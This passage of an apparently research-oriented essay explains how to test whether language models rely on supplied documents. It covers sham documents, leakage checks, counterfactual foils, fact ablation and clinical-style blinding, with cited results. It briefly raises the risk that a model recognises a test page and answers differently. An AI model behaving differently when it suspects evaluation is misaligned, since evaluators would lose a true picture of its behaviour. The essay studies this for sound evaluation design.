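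| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 49.3% | 57.3% | 10.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 7.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 84.7% | −0.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |

More than half of the smallest model's gain came from sections of law that didn't settle the question. Those sections may have contained clues or helped the model recall something from training. They may also simply have made its choices more consistent, which raises its score under strict scoring.

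Shuffling is a convenient way to produce many shams at once, as long as the tester shuffles within groups that share the features to be matched. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) used shuffling to study search rather than answers. The search systems they tested cut documents into passages and turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Many systems first add the passage's heading path, such as "Town pool > Opening hours > Sunday". Any added words change the vector, so better search results might come from the heading's content or just from the extra text.

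To tell these apart, they grouped real heading paths by depth (the number of levels) and shuffled them across documents within each group. The placebo headings therefore had the right format, depth and range of lengths, but came from other documents. A shuffle can give a few passages a heading from their own document by chance, so they also counted those cases.

The results, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten passages covered the evidence, were:

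| Heading added to each passage | Wikipedia articles | Scientific papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Shuffled | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Real | 0.413 | 0.125 |

The differences are small, but real headings beat shuffled ones in both collections by more than chance would explain. Kuehlkamp and colleagues call the shuffled headings "semantically null", which is doubtful for the scientific papers, where shuffled headings did worse than none. A heading from another paper gives false information about the passage, and the gap of 0.016 between real and shuffled headings includes the resulting harm. Real headings beat no headings by about half of that gap.

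Sometimes the tester has to write the sham. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested whether feedback helps small models repair programs. The real feedback listed up to six tests that the program had failed. The placebo had the same number of bullet points, but they were generic statements about requirements. Both prompts had the same layout, failing program and instruction to correct it, and an automatic check confirmed that the programs were identical. Each type of prompt averaged about 1,480 characters. But the bullets differed in vocabulary and in how many numbers they contained, so İşcan doesn't rule out an effect of their surface form.

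Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a task it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. With four more attempts in each arm, the models solved 26 cases with real feedback, 11 with the placebo, 8 when they saw only the failed program, and 26 when they started afresh, with neither the failed program nor feedback. Most likely, showing a model its own failed program does harm, and real feedback makes up for it. The advantage of real feedback over the placebo is less certain, because the placebo did better in a small sample of 60 further cases.

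Finally, the tester should measure the finished shams, since it is easy to plan a match and miss it. Mahadi and colleagues also used 199 bar exam questions, each in Bangla and English, and compared sections of law found by a search with irrelevant sections. Their plan, fixed in advance, required the irrelevant text to be as long as the search results, but their first version was only about a quarter of that length. They rebuilt it to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the search results, and gave the comparison less weight because they had made the new version after the fact.

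Shams and originals can have equal medians and still differ greatly on individual questions, so it is better to match each sham to its own original. Kuehlkamp and colleagues partly did this in a separate comparison of two ways to split documents, where they set the size of the fixed-length passages separately for each document. On the Wikipedia articles, passages from the two methods averaged 255.4 and 259.6 tokens (words or parts of words).

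### Shams are seldom inert

Even a well-matched sham may help or hurt the model that reads it. On the English bar exam questions, the irrelevant law lowered the scores of all six original models by 1.0 to 4.6 points compared with no law, but on the Bangla versions it raised the scores of four of them. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but there is little reason to assume the effect is zero.

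In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) found a much larger effect with competition mathematics. A small Qwen model received a problem and four proposed solutions, and had to produce its own answer. In the relevant cases, all four were wrong. The sham replaced them with solutions to other problems, chosen to be similar in length.

| What the model received with the problem | Correct answers |
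| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29.1% |
| Four wrong solutions to the same problem | 17.3% |
| Four solutions to other problems | 12.7% |

The off-topic solutions lowered the model's score by 16.4 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 24.1). Of its 192 wrong answers in that arm, 104 repeated the answer to one of the unrelated problems. The model may have treated the task as choosing among the solutions instead of solving the problem. The length of the text could also have contributed, and Farmanfarmaian leaves the cause open.

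Results were much worse with either kind of solution than with no solution. Comparing only the two kinds could have hidden this, because results were 4.5 points better with the relevant solutions than with the off-topic ones, which might suggest that the relevant ones were slightly useful (although the interval includes zero). Farmanfarmaian adds that the 4.5 points measure the benefit of relevance only if the two kinds of solution differ in nothing else.

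### Why random documents sometimes seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) reported that adding random documents to a model's input could improve its answers by up to about 35%. If that were generally true, random documents would make a misleading sham, because they would raise the score in the control arm. The finding is also hard to reconcile with results like the 16-point loss.

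Mazuryk and colleagues first repeated the original experiment and got the same pattern. When the useful document came right before the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's score from 56.5% to 58.7%. Adding eight raised the score of MPT, another older model, from 18.1% to 26.1%. They then examined how the experiment was set up.

The instructions told the model to answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. It also passed the instructions to the model as plain text, without the chat format that models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 are trained on. Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings one after another. The table shows the share of correct answers with the useful document alone and with 14 random passages added. Llama 2's first score differs from the one above because this test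 ran the model at higher numerical precision.

| Settings | Llama 2, alone | Llama 2, with random passages | Llama 3, alone | Llama 3, with random passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Limit also raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Five-token and "NO-RES" instructions also removed | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

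In the first row, Llama 3 scored 53 points higher with random passages added, but 73.6% of its outputs with the useful document alone contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding the passages somehow prevented this. In the second row, the models often began with a phrase like "Here is the answer" and ran out of tokens before giving it. In the third, about half of Llama 2's wrong answers with the useful document alone included "NO-RES", although the document contained the answer.

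With all the changes in place, random passages lowered the scores of all five models tested by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. So most of the apparent benefit came from settings that had lowered the comparison arm's scores. But under a differently worded instruction, random passages raised Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4%. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, answering questions from one collection, so newer models may behave differently.

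This explains why random documents once seemed to help, but it doesn't fully explain why the random passages did so little harm when the off-topic mathematics solutions did so much. One difference is that Mazuryk and colleagues left the useful document in place, while the mathematics model had only the problem and the unrelated solutions. Each solution also included a labelled final answer that the model could copy.

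Researchers should check each arm separately for cut-off, malformed and refused answers before comparing scores, because a scoring rule can create an effect by itself. When Mahadi and colleagues gave one model extra training on legal questions, its score appeared to rise by 50 points if they accepted only answers in the required format. The rise was 3 points when they scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so most of the 50-point gain came from learning the format.

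### When the sham still contains the answer

A sham can also resemble the real input too closely. An active placebo might treat the disease, and Cochrane rated the active placebos in its review for this risk. The equivalent in a document test is leakage, where the sham still contains the answer or a clue to it. Leakage raises the score in the sham arm, which makes the model seem less dependent on the real document than it is. A sham that distracts the model has the opposite effect. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible result doesn't prove that the sham was good.

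The first check is to search the sham for the answer in every form it might take. For the pool page, that means searching the title, search preview and main text for "6 p.m.", "18:00" and "six o'clock". İşcan used a program to search every placebo prompt for function names, text from the tests and task identifiers. Farmanfarmaian excluded any off-topic solution whose answer happened to be correct for the problem being tested.

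A word search can miss clues that the model has to reason from. One way to look for them is to test how often a crude rule picks the right answer. On the 150 legal questions, choosing the option that shared the most text with the supplied law was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Mahadi and colleagues found that the same five models still gained 12.0 to 22.8 points from the law on 92 questions where a wrong option shared more text with it than the right one did, so the models weren't just matching words. A tester can apply the same rule to the sham text. If the rule does clearly better than guessing, the sham probably leaks information about the answer.

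A more demanding check is to have a person or another model guess each answer from the sham. If the guesses are better than those made without the shams, something in the text is helping. The reader must not already know the answers, because the improvement could then come from either a clue in the text or a reminder of something the reader knew.

Some leakage may remain even after careful work. To build the irrelevant text for the bar exam questions, Mahadi and colleagues excluded sections that either of their two search methods had found for the same question. Even so, 11 of the 398 question-and-language pairs still shared at least one section with the real results, and they kept those pairs in the analysis. At worst, the 11 pairs could shift the overall score by 2.8 points. That would hardly matter next to a 15-point effect, but several differences on the bar exam questions were smaller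 than 5 points. Repeating the analysis without the 11 pairs would show whether they affected the results.

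## Handling answers the model already knows

Even when a sham passes every leakage check, the model may still answer correctly from parametric memory. As in the Berlin example, it may still have used the real document when given it.

Suppose a model answers all 100 test questions correctly with documents, and 60 of them closed-book. When a tester replaces the documents with shams, the model falls back on memory and still gets those 60 right, so at most 40 answers change, even if the model took all 100 from the documents. The tester then makes a counterfactual edit to each original document, and 95 answers change to the foil. At most 40 of those are on questions the model couldn't answer closed-book, so at least 55 are on questions it could.

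Both results are correct. The model needed the documents for 40 questions and followed them on 95. A tester with only the first result might easily report that the model ignores its documents more than half the time.

### Asking the questions without documents

The first remedy is to ask every question closed-book several times to find out which answers the model already knows. A single run is not enough because the model may guess correctly or miss a question it knows the answer to. With four answer options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time in a single run, but gets at least four of five runs right only 1.6% of the time. This assumes the guesses are independent, so the tester should shuffle the options between runs in case the model favours one position.

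There is also a correction for guessing, which estimates how much a model knows across a whole set of questions. If *acc* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share expected by chance, the share it knows is

*k* = (*acc* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

*CLADE* (2026) applies this formula to a small Qwen model that had to choose which of five diseases a drug treats. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time, so *k* = (0.251 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 6%. The formula doesn't identify which answers make up that 6%, but repeated runs can.

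Screening requires extra model runs and often reduces the number of usable questions. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, wanted to contradict only facts that all five of their models knew. They started with 150 questions on psychology, economics and health, of which 142 suited a plausible false document. Only 86 of those also met the requirement that every model answer correctly at least 80% of the time.

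For open questions, it helps to record what the model said as well as whether it was right. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) labels each closed-book answer as the true answer, the foil, both, another answer or uncertain. If a model already gives the foil closed-book, giving it again after reading an edited document doesn't show that the model used the document.

The screening run also has to be a separate conversation with no document in it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a procedure that asks for the model's own answer while the document is in its context, and notes that this answer is not context-free.

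### Keeping known and unknown questions apart

After screening, it is better to keep both the known and unknown questions and report their results separately. Removal works well on the unknown questions, but a sham test limited to them would cover only subjects the model knows little about. Some tests concentrate on the known questions, as *RAG-Stress* (2026) does in its main test of edited evidence.

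Two rates summarise the results of counterfactual edits. Let *E* be the number of edited cases and *F* the number in which the final answer repeats the altered content. Let *E*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the same counts for known questions only.

Adoption rate = *F* / *E*

Override rate = *F*ₖ / *E*ₖ

In the invented case, the adoption rate is 95/100, or 95%, and the override rate is at least 55/60, or 92%.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate both for real models. Its 1,827 questions cover events between January 2020 and April 2024, all before the reported end of the models' training data. Each question came with a true passage, a false one supporting a foil, and one that lacked the answer, all of similar length. The basic instructions were to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge, and to give the answer the model believed if they conflicted. The table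 shows the results with the false passages for the 1,825 questions with complete data.

| Model | Known questions | Override rate | Adoption rate, unknown questions | Adoption rate, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 42.7% |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 21.9% | 53.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1,091 | 74.1% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 70.0% | 92.8% | 80.8% |
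| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |

All five models adopted the foil much more often when they didn't know the answer, so the overall rate in the last column depends partly on how much each model knows. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same overall rate, but their override rates differ by nearly 7 points. DeepSeek-V3 knew fewer of the answers, which raised its overall rate.

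Splitting the questions reduces precision because each group is smaller than the whole set. GPT-5.1 had only 403 unknown questions. The groups may also differ in ways other than what the model knows, such as how obscure the events are. Lai and Huang sorted the questions using a single closed-book run, so some are probably in the wrong group.

### Planting a foil

Counterfactual edits also work on questions whose answers the model already knows, provided the foil is well chosen. The foil should be the same kind of thing as the true answer. *Believed but Not Said* takes some of its foils from other questions on the same topic that ask for the same kind of fact, and matches the form of the true answer, such as a four-digit year. The rest of the document has to fit the foil, so if the closing time on the pool page changes, the note about last entry has to change too.

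How far the false answer is from the truth can decide the result. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) showed this in *ClashEval*, an early test with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They changed the answers in the documents by graded amounts, from slight to absurd. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg, the correct dose, with it. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. A tester who had tried only 300 mg would have seen no sign that the model used the document.

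Wu and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its closed-book answer, as measured by its token probabilities, the less often it followed the document. The size of this effect varied by subject. An adoption rate therefore depends on the model, the foils and the questions used.

Trying several foils per question gives a stronger result than trying one. In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wrote documents with a placeholder for the key fact, filled it with different values and asked the same question each time. A model that answers from memory will give the same answer whatever the value, so it can match at most one of them. The main work is making sure every value fits the text. In a check under the easiest conditions, several leading models failed on about 30% of the samples, and people had to check and correct those samples by hand.

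Grading adds some uncertainty. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), false passages changed the answers of a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model on 46%, 54% and 42% of questions. Grading the same stored answers by different rules gave 45%, 51% and 40%. Among questions where the models had given a different definite answer closed-book, the rates were 41%, 53% and 41%. These last rates are not quite override rates, because the closed-book answer didn't have to be right.

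### Using facts the model cannot have learned

Another approach is to ask about invented facts, or about events that happened after the model's training data ended. If the model has no answer in memory, a plain sham is enough.

Good invented documents take a lot of work to produce. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned 17,954 of them, each about 1,000 words long and with five questions. Each document took people between 1 and 1.5 hours to write and annotate, or at least about 18,000 hours in total. The documents are also useful only for a limited time, because anything published online may end up in the training data of later models. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues released theirs in five parts over a year. They treated the first part as possibly leaked as soon as they had sent it to outside companies' models for testing.

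All the models Monteiro and colleagues compared did worse on invented documents than on TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real facts. They took this as a hint that models rely on memory, but the invented documents may just be harder. *MemoReason* (2026) removes this ambiguity by generating factual and fictional versions from the same templates, so the document's structure and the question's logic stay the same.

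Questions about recent events are easier to collect, but a model may already know some of the answers. Lai and Huang also used 1,802 questions based on events from November 2024 to April 2026, and the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of them correctly closed-book. One question came from an entry for April 2026 but asked which office Justin Fairfax had held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. The tester also has to keep replacing the questions as later models train on the events.

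A test with only new or invented facts would show that GPT-5.1 can take answers from a passage, but even with perfect material it would greatly overstate how often the model does so on subjects it knows. Under the basic instructions, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers about the recent events, compared with 42.7% for the older ones.

### Fact Ablated Evaluation

Removing the evidence can work as a control on questions the model can already answer, if the task makes the remembered answer wrong. Fact-checking does this when the instructions require the model to judge a claim only by the evidence supplied. Without evidence, the correct verdict is "not enough information", even if the model knows the claim is true.

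Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, built a test on this, called Fact Ablated Evaluation. It has four steps:

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
2. The tester deletes those sentences and asks again about the same claim.
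3. The model returns a new verdict, perhaps citing other sentences, and the tester deletes those too.
4. This continues for four rounds after the first verdict.

The experiment used only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, and scored every answer against the original verdict, even after the evidence was removed. A checker that relies on the evidence should therefore start with high accuracy and fall to zero once the evidence is gone. The table shows results for FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns give the share of its starting accuracy that each model lost.

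| Model | Starting accuracy | Lost after one round | Lost after four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard training on claims and evidence | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 99.1% | 99.99% |

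Deng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary models rely more on memory than on the evidence seems too strong. If memory had supplied most of the verdicts that survived the first round, deleting more sentences should have made little difference, but Gemini and Qwen had lost nearly all their accuracy by the fourth round. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, all four untrained models lost at least 93%. Many verdicts may have survived early on because other sentences stated the same fact, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The Llama model's results on FEVER are better evidence of memory, since it still gave the original verdict on about 27% of claims after four rounds.

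A run with no sentences would help separate these explanations. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison after deleting a fact from a model's database. If the model still answers correctly with retrieval off, the fact is probably in its parameters. If it answers correctly only with retrieval on, other entries in the database helped.

In the last two rows of the table, two versions of one model had almost the same accuracy, but one kept its verdicts without the evidence and the other did not. Only the second version was trained on each claim both with and without its evidence, and it learned to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. The first version had no training examples with that verdict, so it may have become less likely to abstain rather than more reliant on memory.

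The second version's near-perfect score doesn't prove that it reads the evidence closely, either. A model could check whether a relevant sentence is present and then give its verdict from memory. Reversing the sentence's meaning would catch this. The test is also slow, since four rounds of removal mean five runs for every claim.

### Hiding a drug's name, or changing it

A model can also reconstruct what the tester has removed. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked language models to predict the results of clinical trials from their descriptions. For each of 878 comparisons from 655 trials, the model estimated the difference between two arms in the share of patients with a given outcome. Koyun measured skill as the fractional reduction in squared error relative to always predicting the average difference in earlier trials.

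Claude Sonnet 5 had a skill of 0.570 when the drug was named and 0.462 when everything identifying the treatment was hidden. Naming the treatment removed only 20% of the error left when it was hidden (95% confidence interval 8% to 31%). Most of the model's apparent skill at predicting what a drug does came from the rest of the description, such as the disease and the outcome measured.

But the rest of the description also contained clues to the drug. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the version with the treatment hidden and guessed the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. The same guesses matched randomly chosen trials 2% and 1% of the time. The 20% therefore understates how much the predictions depend on the drug.

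Koyun then replaced the drug with an unrelated one. Trials for heart and metabolic conditions got loratadine, an allergy drug, and the others got ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol. This made the squared error 87% larger than when no drug was named. In another test, swapping the descriptions of the two arms reversed the predicted direction in 86% of the 742 comparisons where the model had predicted a real difference. Both tests used a fuller description that included some text posted with the trial results, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.570 and 0.462. Still, they provide much better evidence that the model uses the drug's identity than the removal test does.

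Some of the trial results could have been in the models' training data. Koyun checked this with Llama 3.1 70B, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the model's training data ended. Naming the drug removed 1% of the remaining error in those trials, compared with 10% in the others, but the intervals were too wide to tell whether memorized results explained the gap.

### When resisting a document is good judgment

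If a tester changes the pool's page to 4 p.m. and the assistant still answers "6 p.m.", the assistant is right about the pool, so an adoption rate of 100% shouldn't be the goal. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that methods that always follow the document fail when the document is wrong, while a method that always relies on memory gains nothing from a correct document. A low adoption rate therefore can't by itself show that a model ignores true documents.

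*ClashEval* has good evidence that the two can come apart. The table compares two of its models.

| Model | Correct closed-book | Correct with true document | Followed a false document when memory was right | Followed a true document when memory was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 94.1% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 46.3% | 93.9% | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o, but the two models used true documents equally well. Ranking them by override rate alone would wrongly suggest that Claude Opus made less use of its documents.

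These models are from 2024, but *FutureBench* supports the same point with newer ones. GPT-5.1 adopted only 33.1% of the foils on questions it could already answer closed-book. When given a true passage, it answered 92.3% of all the older questions correctly. Memory can't account for all of that, because the model answered only 78% correctly closed-book. Even if it got all of those right again with the passage, it must also have answered about 65% of the remaining questions correctly.

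Adoption of false passages and use of true ones can move in opposite directions. In a second set of instructions, Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was reliable but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. GPT-5.1's adoption rate on the older questions rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, while its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. It refused to answer nearly all the questions it no longer got right. In a third set, they warned that the passage might be misleading and told the models to give priority to their own knowledge. Adoption fell for all five models, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

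The instructions also determine which behaviour is right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats a request to answer only from the document as a different task from a request to use the model's own knowledge. If the user asks what the page says, an assistant that answers "6 p.m." has made a mistake, whatever the pool's real hours are. Asking only for what the document says makes low adoption easier to interpret, but testing how an assistant normally behaves requires keeping its normal instructions.

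The safest way to test whether a model uses true documents is to compare real documents with shams on questions it can't already answer, because it has no correct answer in memory to prefer over the document's. When the model does know the answer, the wording of its reply can help show whether it read the document. If an assistant replies that the pool closes at 6 p.m. although the page lists 4 p.m., it has clearly read the page, but a reply of only "6 p.m." doesn't show whether it has. Luo and colleagues found that models that pointed out such a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, although only about a third of responses in their multiple-choice tests mentioned it.

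## Keeping the model and the graders unaware of which input is sham

If an assistant notices that it is being tested and replies, "This page looks like part of a test", its answer may no longer show how it treats an ordinary page. Graders can also bias the comparison if they know which answers came from shams and mark those more harshly. Clinical trials deal with both problems by blinding, which keeps the people involved from knowing which arm a case belongs to.

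### Whom to blind, and why

Several groups of people can bias a trial, and each has a counterpart in a test with documents.

| Who knows the arm | What can go wrong | Counterpart in a document test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | They expect more from the real treatment and report more relief | The model that answers |
| Care providers | They give one arm more help of other kinds (performance bias) | The staff and software that run the test |
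| Outcome assessors | Knowing the arm influences their ratings (detection bias) | The people or models that grade the answers |
| Analysts | They choose the analysis that favours the treatment | Whoever excludes cases and calculates the scores |

Boutron, Guittet and colleagues (2007), in *Reporting Methods of Blinding in Randomized Trials Assessing Nonpharmacological Treatments*, mention a trial in which neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received saw a benefit, but blinded neurologists didn't. They also collected blinding methods from 123 reports on surgery, devices, rehabilitation and similar treatments. Surgeons always know which operation they performed, but the staff who care for the patient afterwards don't have to. In 12 of the studies, researchers hid the hypothesis from the patients. In one, stroke patients knew that the trial compared two procedures, but not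 that one of them was a control.

In most document tests, as in the stroke trial, nobody tells the model that some pages are shams. It is easier to overlook bias from the people running the test. If a tester reruns garbled answers in the real arm but leaves them in the sham arm, the real arm will score higher for reasons unrelated to the documents. The simplest protection is a script that applies the same retry rule to every arm.

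### How much blinding changes results

Large reviews differ on how much blinding matters. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments in 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies that made this kind of comparison and found modest differences. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 such studies and found large differences.

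The table shows ratios of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means treatments look better in trials without blinding. If the ratio is 0.69, a treatment that doesn't change the odds of a bad outcome in blinded trials would appear to cut them by 31% in unblinded ones.

| Review | Who was not blind | Outcomes | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Patients | Reported by patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
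| Pitre and colleagues | Patients | Yes-or-no outcomes | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Wang and colleagues | Patients | Reported by patients | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Assessors | Subjective | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors | Yes-or-no outcomes | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Wang and colleagues | Assessors | Subjective | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The disagreement may come partly from the type of comparison. Trials with and without blinding can differ in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from trials that include both blinded and unblinded patients or assessors. Pitre and colleagues found only one study that compared blinded and unblinded patients within trials, and it covered complementary and alternative treatments. If the ratio of 0.36 comes mostly from the same evidence, it may not apply to medicine in general.

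The effect of unblinded assessors probably also depends on how subjective the outcome is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports a ratio for unblinded assessors of 1.01 in studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes, but 0.64 in a study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes. This makes sense, because knowing the arm can't easily change a count of deaths. But Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear link between the effect of blinding and how subjective the outcome was.

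Finally, some trials in the blinded group may not have been blind in practice, which would make blinding look less important than it is. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials use blinding. The case is even stronger for document tests, because hiding the arm from a grader takes almost no effort.

### Measuring whether the blinding worked

The usual check is to ask patients which treatment they think they received. Few trials do this. Boutron and colleagues found a check described in 21 of the 123 reports they collected, and Karjalainen and colleagues found one in 13 of the 62 placebo-controlled surgical trials they reviewed.

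Two indices summarise the guesses. The Bang index gives each arm its own number:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all cases in the arm

"Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and random guessing gives about 0.

Suppose a tester shows a model 100 sham pages and 100 real ones and asks which is which.

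| Pages | Called sham | Called real | Don't know | Bang index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 sham | 70 | 20 | 10 | (70 − 20)/100 = 0.50 |
| 100 real | 30 | 60 | 10 | (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30 |

The tester would get an index of 0.50 if, out of 100 shams, the model recognised 50, guessed on 40 and got half of those right, and gave no guess on 10. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.66.

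The James index combines both arms. Let *d* be the share of "don't know" answers, *w* the share of wrong answers among guesses, and *e* the share of wrong answers expected by chance.

James index = [1 + *d* + (1 − *d*)*K*] / 2, where *K* = (*w* − *e*) / *e*

Here *d* is 20/200 = 0.10, *w* is 50/180 = 0.278 and *e* is 0.5. That makes *K* −0.444 and the index 0.35. The index runs from 0, when every guess is right, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know". Random guessing with no "don't know" answers gives 0.5.

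The Bang index is more useful here because the two arms can go wrong in different ways. If the model calls every page real, the James index is 0.5, but the Bang index is −1 for the shams and 1 for the real pages, which shows that the model gave the same answer every time. Either arm's index alone would be misleading, because a model that can't tell the pages apart but is suspicious of everything will have a high index for shams and an equally low one for real pages.

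In *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, Cheon, Park and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in acupuncture trials. In trials where researchers told patients openly about the placebo, the average index was 0.42 with real acupuncture and −0.16 with the placebo. Patients in both arms tended to believe they had received the real treatment, perhaps because they hoped they had.

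Cheon and colleagues treated values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. Arandjelović (2012), in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, objects that such thresholds have no principled basis and that one person's answer can move a trial across them. He also criticises the James index for giving a perfect score when every guess is wrong, even though someone who consistently swaps the two arms can tell them apart.

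A value near zero doesn't prove much in a small trial, either. *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS* reports a trial of electrical brain stimulation. Of the 12 players in the active group, five guessed correctly, four guessed wrong and three were unsure. The index was 0.08 and the researchers concluded that blinding had succeeded, but the interval ran from −0.40 to 0.57, which includes the 0.50 from the invented example.

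### Guessing from side effects and guessing from benefit

Psychedelic drugs are an extreme case of functional unblinding, because most people notice when they have taken one. In a trial of MDMA with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, 94% of the drug group and 75% of the placebo group guessed their group correctly, as Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023) point out in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* describes a trial that used a low dose of niacin as the control to preserve the blinding, but staff still guessed correctly in 28 of 29 cases. Kéri (2026), in *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, cites a review of 112 psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which checked the blinding.

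Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, developed a way to estimate what a trial would have found if patients had guessed at random. The correct-guess-rate adjustment has three steps:

1. Divide the results into four groups by treatment (drug or placebo) and guess (drug or placebo).
2. Draw random samples from models of these groups so that half the cases come from patients who guessed right and half from patients who guessed wrong.
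3. Compare drug with placebo in the new sample, and average the results over 100 such samples.

They tested it on simulated trials in which the drug did nothing, but patients who believed they had taken it reported feeling better. When 70% of patients guessed their treatment correctly, the standard analysis found a significant effect in 78% of the trials. After the adjustment, the figure was 3%.

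They then applied it to a real trial of microdosing, which means regularly taking very small amounts of a psychedelic. Participants guessed correctly 72% of the time. Before the adjustment, microdoses had a significant effect on five measures, including mood and creativity. Afterwards, only the effect on self-reported energy remained, and it shrank from 11.5 to 6.8 points.

But patients can also guess correctly because the treatment helped them. Flameling and colleagues describe a proposal to separate "benign" unblinding, which comes from benefit, from "malicious" unblinding, which comes from side effects. Adjusting for benign unblinding can remove a real effect.

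Suppose 60 of 100 patients improve on a drug and 30 of 100 improve on a placebo. Everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", so 65% guess correctly. If we reweight the patients so that right and wrong guesses count equally overall, the improvement rates become 44.7% for the drug and 44.3% for the placebo. This adjustment removes almost all of a 30-point benefit, even though the guesses had no effect on recovery.

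People who guess their trial arm from side effects don't always change their behaviour. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026) surveyed participants in two fertility trials with a sham procedure. Over half guessed their arm, with pain and bleeding as important clues. The survey found no consistent evidence that this changed their behaviour, though it relied on participants' own reports.

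### What to hide from a model

The distinction between side effects and benefit also applies to documents. A model might identify a sham because the editing left marks, which is a flaw in the sham. It might also identify one because it looked for the closing time and didn't find it. A model should do this, since noticing that a document doesn't answer the question is part of using evidence well.

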